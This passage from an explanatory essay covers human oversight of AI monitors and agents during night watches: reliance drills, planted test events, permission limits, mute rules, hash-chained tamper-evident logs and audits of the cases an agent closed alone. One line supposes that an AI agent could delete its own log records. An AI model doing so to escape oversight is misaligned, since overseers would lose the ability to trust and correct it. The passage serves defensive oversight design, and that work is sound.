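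The effect can last for at least a couple of hours. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had an automated aid give 44 of 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of a session. When the aid was wrong at the end, two of those 44 followed it, compared with nine of the other 44. It made no significant difference whether the aid had been right five or 20 times in between. Dissanayake's programmers seemed to lose their caution much sooner. None of these experiments shows how much of the effect remains after six months.

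The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training can't prevent automation bias. These results are compatible with that, since training reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. Training can also lower trust in the aid. In Reichenbach's longer sessions, trust fell sharply after the early failure and was still below the other group's after 15 correct diagnoses. If a real monitor is very reliable, such distrust will lead people to ignore some good alerts.

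### Reliance drills

Unlike training, which takes place before the watch, a reliance drill tests people while they work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly putting a mistake into an AI system's advice to see whether the user rejects it. For example, a hospital could instruct a language model to give medical students a convincing but wrong diagnosis.

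The organisers of a drill first choose a mistake that is serious enough to matter but not too obvious. They assess what could go wrong, run the drill, repair any harm and explain the drill to the people they tested. Someone who fails gets a warning, then a training course if they keep failing. If many people fail, the organisation should redesign the work or even remove the AI.

Hunter and colleagues compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. They propose the drills but did not test them, so it is unknown whether they would reduce over-reliance. They also warn that staff might become anxious, trust the AI too little, or switch to tools that nobody monitors. A drill during an emergency could be dangerous, so doctors might need the power to suspend it. In nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

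At night, a monitor can fail to raise an alert as well as give wrong advice, and staff who rely on it may then miss the problem. To test for these omission errors, the organisers of a drill have to withhold an alert. For example, a hospital could feed recorded readings of failing breathing into the channel of an empty bed and suppress the alarm, so that a nurse would notice only by looking at the readings.

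### Planted tests at airports

Airports have done something similar for years. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was fake. These tests measure how well screeners detect threats and give them practice with events that would otherwise be extremely rare.

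Practice of this kind seems to help. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes a simulated camera surveillance task in which people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours. They made fewer errors when threats were more frequent.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, provides the best evidence that the airport tests measure real detection ability. The study analysed about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners at a European airport. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% better odds of finding a real item.

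However, a person's score is reliable only after many tests. Each screener had to see about 100 planted images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than chance. Psychologists recommend at least 80% if the score affects somebody's job, which took an average of 214 images. With one planted event per shift and ten night shifts a month, a watchkeeper would need almost two years to complete 214 tests. Most night teams should therefore use planted tests to judge the team and its equipment, not to rank individuals.

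The tests also get easier as people learn the pictures. The airport's detection rate rose over four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they recognised the images. As it rose, the scores became less useful for distinguishing stronger screeners from weaker ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

Some planted images also look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible flaws in about one in six, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimate that badly aligned images lowered the airport's miss rate only slightly, from 12.8% to 11.7%.

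People who see only fake threats may also stop expecting real ones. An engineer who learns that an alert was a test could overlook a real fault that happens at the same time, so the watchkeeper should look again after every test, as airport screeners do.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose that a monitor misses a share *m* of planted events. The probability of seeing at least one miss in *n* independent tests is

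1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If the monitor misses 5% of events, the probability of seeing at least one miss in 59 tests is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. The table shows how many tests a team would need at other miss rates, and how long it would wait if it relied instead on real events that occur once in 50 nights.

| True miss rate | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing a miss | Wait for that many real events |
|---|---|---|
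| 20% | 14 | About 2 years |
| 5% | 59 | About 8 years |
| 1% | 299 | About 41 years |

If a monitor passes all 59 tests, the team can be fairly confident that it misses less than 5% of such events. The planted events must resemble real ones and differ from one another, because playing the same recording 59 times shows little more than playing it once. A single miss is hard to interpret, because even a monitor that misses only 1% of events would fail at least one of the 59 tests about 45% of the time.

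A few quiet nights prove much less. Suppose a monitor never raises a false alarm and detects 95% of real events, which still occur once in 50 nights. It would stay silent for a week about 87% of the time, while a broken monitor would always stay silent. A silent week is therefore very slight evidence against the monitor, and a team that initially thought there was a 10% chance it was broken should raise that to about 11%.

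Silence is stronger evidence of a fault when a monitor normally raises more false alarms. The monitor in the earlier example raised 4.8 false alarms a night, so a single night without any would be a good reason to check whether it was working.

### Limits on what the machine may do

The main protection against overreach is to limit the machine's permissions, as Google does with its agents. *While the human's away, do the agents slip into foul play?* (Yuvanelis, 2026) describes a small example. Yuvanelis, a software developer, has a scheduled job that starts AI coding assistants between 2 and 5 a.m. The assistants work in separate copies of the code that can't send changes to the shared repository. The job submits their finished work to the repository as proposals, which Yuvanelis reviews in the morning.

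The job also had a limit of 12 sessions a night. One night, a fault made it repeatedly start assistants for the same two projects, and the limit stopped it after 12 attempts. Without the limit, the job could have continued until 5 a.m. Such limits delay useful work until someone is awake, but they cap the damage from mistakes that nobody predicted.

### Checking that silence means quiet

In the morning, Yuvanelis found a report headlined "A quiet night". Below the headline, 12 lines wrongly reported that assistants had finished work but that the job had failed to send it. No assistant had started, because the program that ran them had moved the day before and every launch failed at once.

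Yuvanelis had sensibly required a report even when there was nothing to report, so that a missing report would reveal that the job had stopped. Such a regular signal is often called a heartbeat. The job was running, but what it reported was wrong. To detect finished work, it compared each assistant's copy of the code with the version in the shared repository. A new copy had no version there, so the lookup failed. The job treated that failure as a difference, so it would have reported finished work every night, whatever the assistants did.

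The same message had appeared 12 times two nights earlier, after real coding sessions, and Yuvanelis hadn't questioned it. Running the check with a deliberately missing assistant exposed the fault immediately. Yuvanelis concludes that a status report should be tested on a night when its message ought to be different.

The repaired job records the state of the code before and after each session. If nothing has changed and the session lasted less than 30 seconds, the job reports a failed start. That is better, but the job also reports a failed start when a harmless command finishes instantly, and an assistant that gets stuck for several minutes appears to have just produced nothing.

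Different signals rule out different failures.

| Signal | What it confirms | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program sends a heartbeat | The program is running | It may have no data |
| Fresh data arrive from every sensor | The sensors and connections work | The classifier may miss events |
| A planted event raises an alert | Detection works for that kind of event | The alert may reach nobody |
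| A person acknowledges the alert | Somebody received it | They may not act on it |

Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said that the network's data had looked normal and that the company didn't specifically monitor whether emergency calls were being carried (iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*). Schott's review found that Optus had national totals for emergency calls, but a failure in some regions didn't show up in them.

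Regular test calls from each region would have been a better check. If each call had a 75% chance of failing, the chance of three in a row connecting was 0.25³, or 1.6%. With one call every ten minutes, Optus would almost certainly have had a warning within half an hour. The tests would need several models of phone, because some found another network more easily than others. They would also need an automatic system to answer them, to avoid taking up emergency operators' time.

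### Who may mute an alert, and for how long

People have good reasons to mute alerts, such as planned repairs or a faulty sensor. But muting is dangerous when it covers too much or continues after the reason for it has passed. Nokia dismissed an alert minutes after the Optus upgrade began, attributing it to the planned work. After a second alert about half an hour later, Optus asked whether it was related to the upgrade, but nobody investigated. The upgrade had cut off emergency calls, so the alerts may well have been related to it, and that connection was a reason to investigate them.

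A rule could require engineers to list, before starting work, which alerts they expect and for how long. The watchkeeper would mute only those alerts, and the engineers would stop work if any other alert went off. Every mute would be logged with a name and a reason. It would expire automatically, and would end at handover unless the incoming watchkeeper renewed it. Nobody on the watch should be able to mute the alarm that signals that a monitor has failed.

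The case for these rules comes from accidents, including the deaths in Essex where staff had reset alarms, rather than from a comparison of different rules. People may also bypass alerts that keep returning, as ships' crews have done with alarm circuits that annoyed them, so a mute has to last long enough for someone to fix the cause.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

Staff on the Essex wards and on BBC Marmara falsified their records, and an AI agent with enough access could delete its own. The system should therefore write its log to storage that neither the watchkeeper nor the machine can edit. Engineers can also link the entries. A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does, so each entry can include the code of the one before:

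code of entry *i* = hash(text of entry *i*, code of entry *i* − 1)

Changing one entry then alters every later code. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so an outside party should keep a copy of the latest one.

Storage costs little, though patients and staff may object to detailed records of their nights. A protected log also preserves mistakes. If Yuvanelis's job had used one, the log would have kept a permanent record of work that never happened. Yuvanelis needed the launcher's original error message, but the file containing it no longer existed, and the message survived only in a diagnosis written that evening. The log should keep the raw data as well as the machine's conclusions, and for longer than the 30 days in the IMO code, so that auditors can find rare misses.

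### Reviewing what the machine handled alone

People usually review a monitor's alerts because those are what they see. In RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026), the consultant Leigh Coney recommends also sampling the cases the system cleared and judging them from the original data, as if the machine had given no answer. Coney also suggests tracking how often people check the machine and how often a check changes the outcome. If the checking rate falls, either the machine has improved or people have stopped looking.

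*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a similar practice for technicians who watch for cyberattacks on submarines. The system would save every case it handled alone and periodically force the technician to review a sample. Neither source reports a trial of its proposal.

Random sampling works well when errors are common but badly when they are rare. If an agent closes 40 alerts a night and 5% of its closures are wrong, a team that reviews five a night will probably find a wrong one within 12 nights. But in the earlier example, only one silent minute in 480,000 contained a missed event. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the team would have to review about 1.4 million silent minutes, or 3,000 nights. It would do better to review minutes that scored just below the threshold, plant test events, and trace every known harm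 back to what the monitor recorded.

People who are not on watch should do some of this review. Coney argues that anyone under pressure from a live queue will defer to the tool they are supposed to be auditing. Gaube and colleagues give a hospital example in which a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while safety officers monitor the AI for gradual changes in performance. This takes skilled staff away from other work, and it finds errors only after they have happened.

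How an auditor treats mistakes also matters. Schott attributed the Optus mistakes to "a lack of care" and poor discipline. Surfing Complexity objects that this leaves the useful questions unanswered, such as why Nokia's engineers picked the old procedure. An auditor who asks only who was careless will probably learn less each time, because people will stop volunteering information.

### Do the checks become routine too?

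One objection to these practices is that they give tired people more to do, and that people will soon perform the checks without thinking. The evidence largely supports this worry. Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous requests after clicking through many harmless ones, and three reviewers at Nokia missed the same omission. In Reichenbach's experiment, five of the 11 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings that contradicted it, but four of those five seem not to have taken the information in.

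Adding reviewers is therefore a poor answer. One careful reviewer who catches 70% of errors is better than three inattentive ones who each catch 20%, because the three together catch only 49% even if they work independently (1 − 0.8³).

A safeguard can also cause new problems. Optus had cut a timer for emergency calls from 600 seconds to 10 so that certain phones could retry sooner. During the outage, the shorter setting seems to have made it harder for phones to switch to another network.

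But the objection applies less to some checks than to others. Machines can send heartbeat signals and make test calls all night without tiring anybody, and auditors can do much of the review by day. The remaining checks should require an answer that a person can't give without looking, such as a breathing rate. The team can plant errors to test whether a check still catches anything, and should drop or redesign it if it doesn't. Conklin and colleagues would also reduce low-value requests when signals such as the number of nearby ships suggest that the crew is busy, though they admit that letting the machine handle more at those times could encourage complacency.

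### One night, from handover to review

At a hypothetical phone company that has adopted these practices, one engineer is awake on watch from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. An AI monitor looks for faults in each region, and an AI agent may restart standby servers but can't change the route for emergency calls. A duty manager is asleep but on call.

| Time | What happens | Who holds the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | The evening engineer describes two open faults and a muted alert. The night engineer repeats them back and lets the mute lapse. | The night engineer takes the watch |
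| 22:15 | The engineer makes a test call fail on purpose, and the alert arrives within two minutes. | The monitor detects, the engineer confirms |
| 00:10 | A contractor starts an upgrade and lists two expected alerts. The engineer mutes those two for 20 minutes. | The engineer decides what to mute |
| 00:16 | Emergency test calls fail in one region, which was not on the list. The engineer orders the contractor to undo the change, then calls the manager. | The monitor observes and alerts, the engineer judges, acts and calls |
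| 00:25 | Test calls connect again. The manager follows a written rule and postpones the upgrade until daytime. | The manager decides about the upgrade, the engineer keeps the watch |
| 03:10 | An audit program plants a fault in a dummy region and withholds the alert. | The engineer has to notice it |
| 04:30 | The engineer reviews five alerts that the agent closed alone. In one, it restarted the same server twice without finding the cause. | The engineer judges, and stops further restarts of that server |
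| 05:00 | The engineer notices the planted fault during an hourly look at the regional data. | The engineer observes and records |
| 06:00 | The morning engineer repeats back the night's events and accepts the watch. | The morning engineer takes the watch |
| 09:00 | A reviewer who was not on the watch compares the log with customers' complaints and the planted test. | The reviewer audits both the person and the machines |

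The log records every step automatically, but the engineer has to add the reasons for each decision. The manager wrote the rule during the day because someone who has just woken up shouldn't have to weigh the risks of an upgrade.

The added work is modest, at 66 minutes or about 14% of the watch. This includes two ten-minute handovers, a five-minute test, seven hourly looks of three minutes each and 20 minutes of forced review. Most of this work also gives the engineer a reason to look at the network when attention is likely to fade.

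At the morning review, the reviewer sees that the engineer took 110 minutes to notice the planted fault and had overlooked it at the 4 a.m. check. The reviewer can't judge much about the engineer from one late detection, so they add it to the team's results and check whether the fault was easy to see on the screen. The repeated restart needs a quicker response, so the reviewer bars the agent from restarting any server twice in one night until someone has found out why the server failed.
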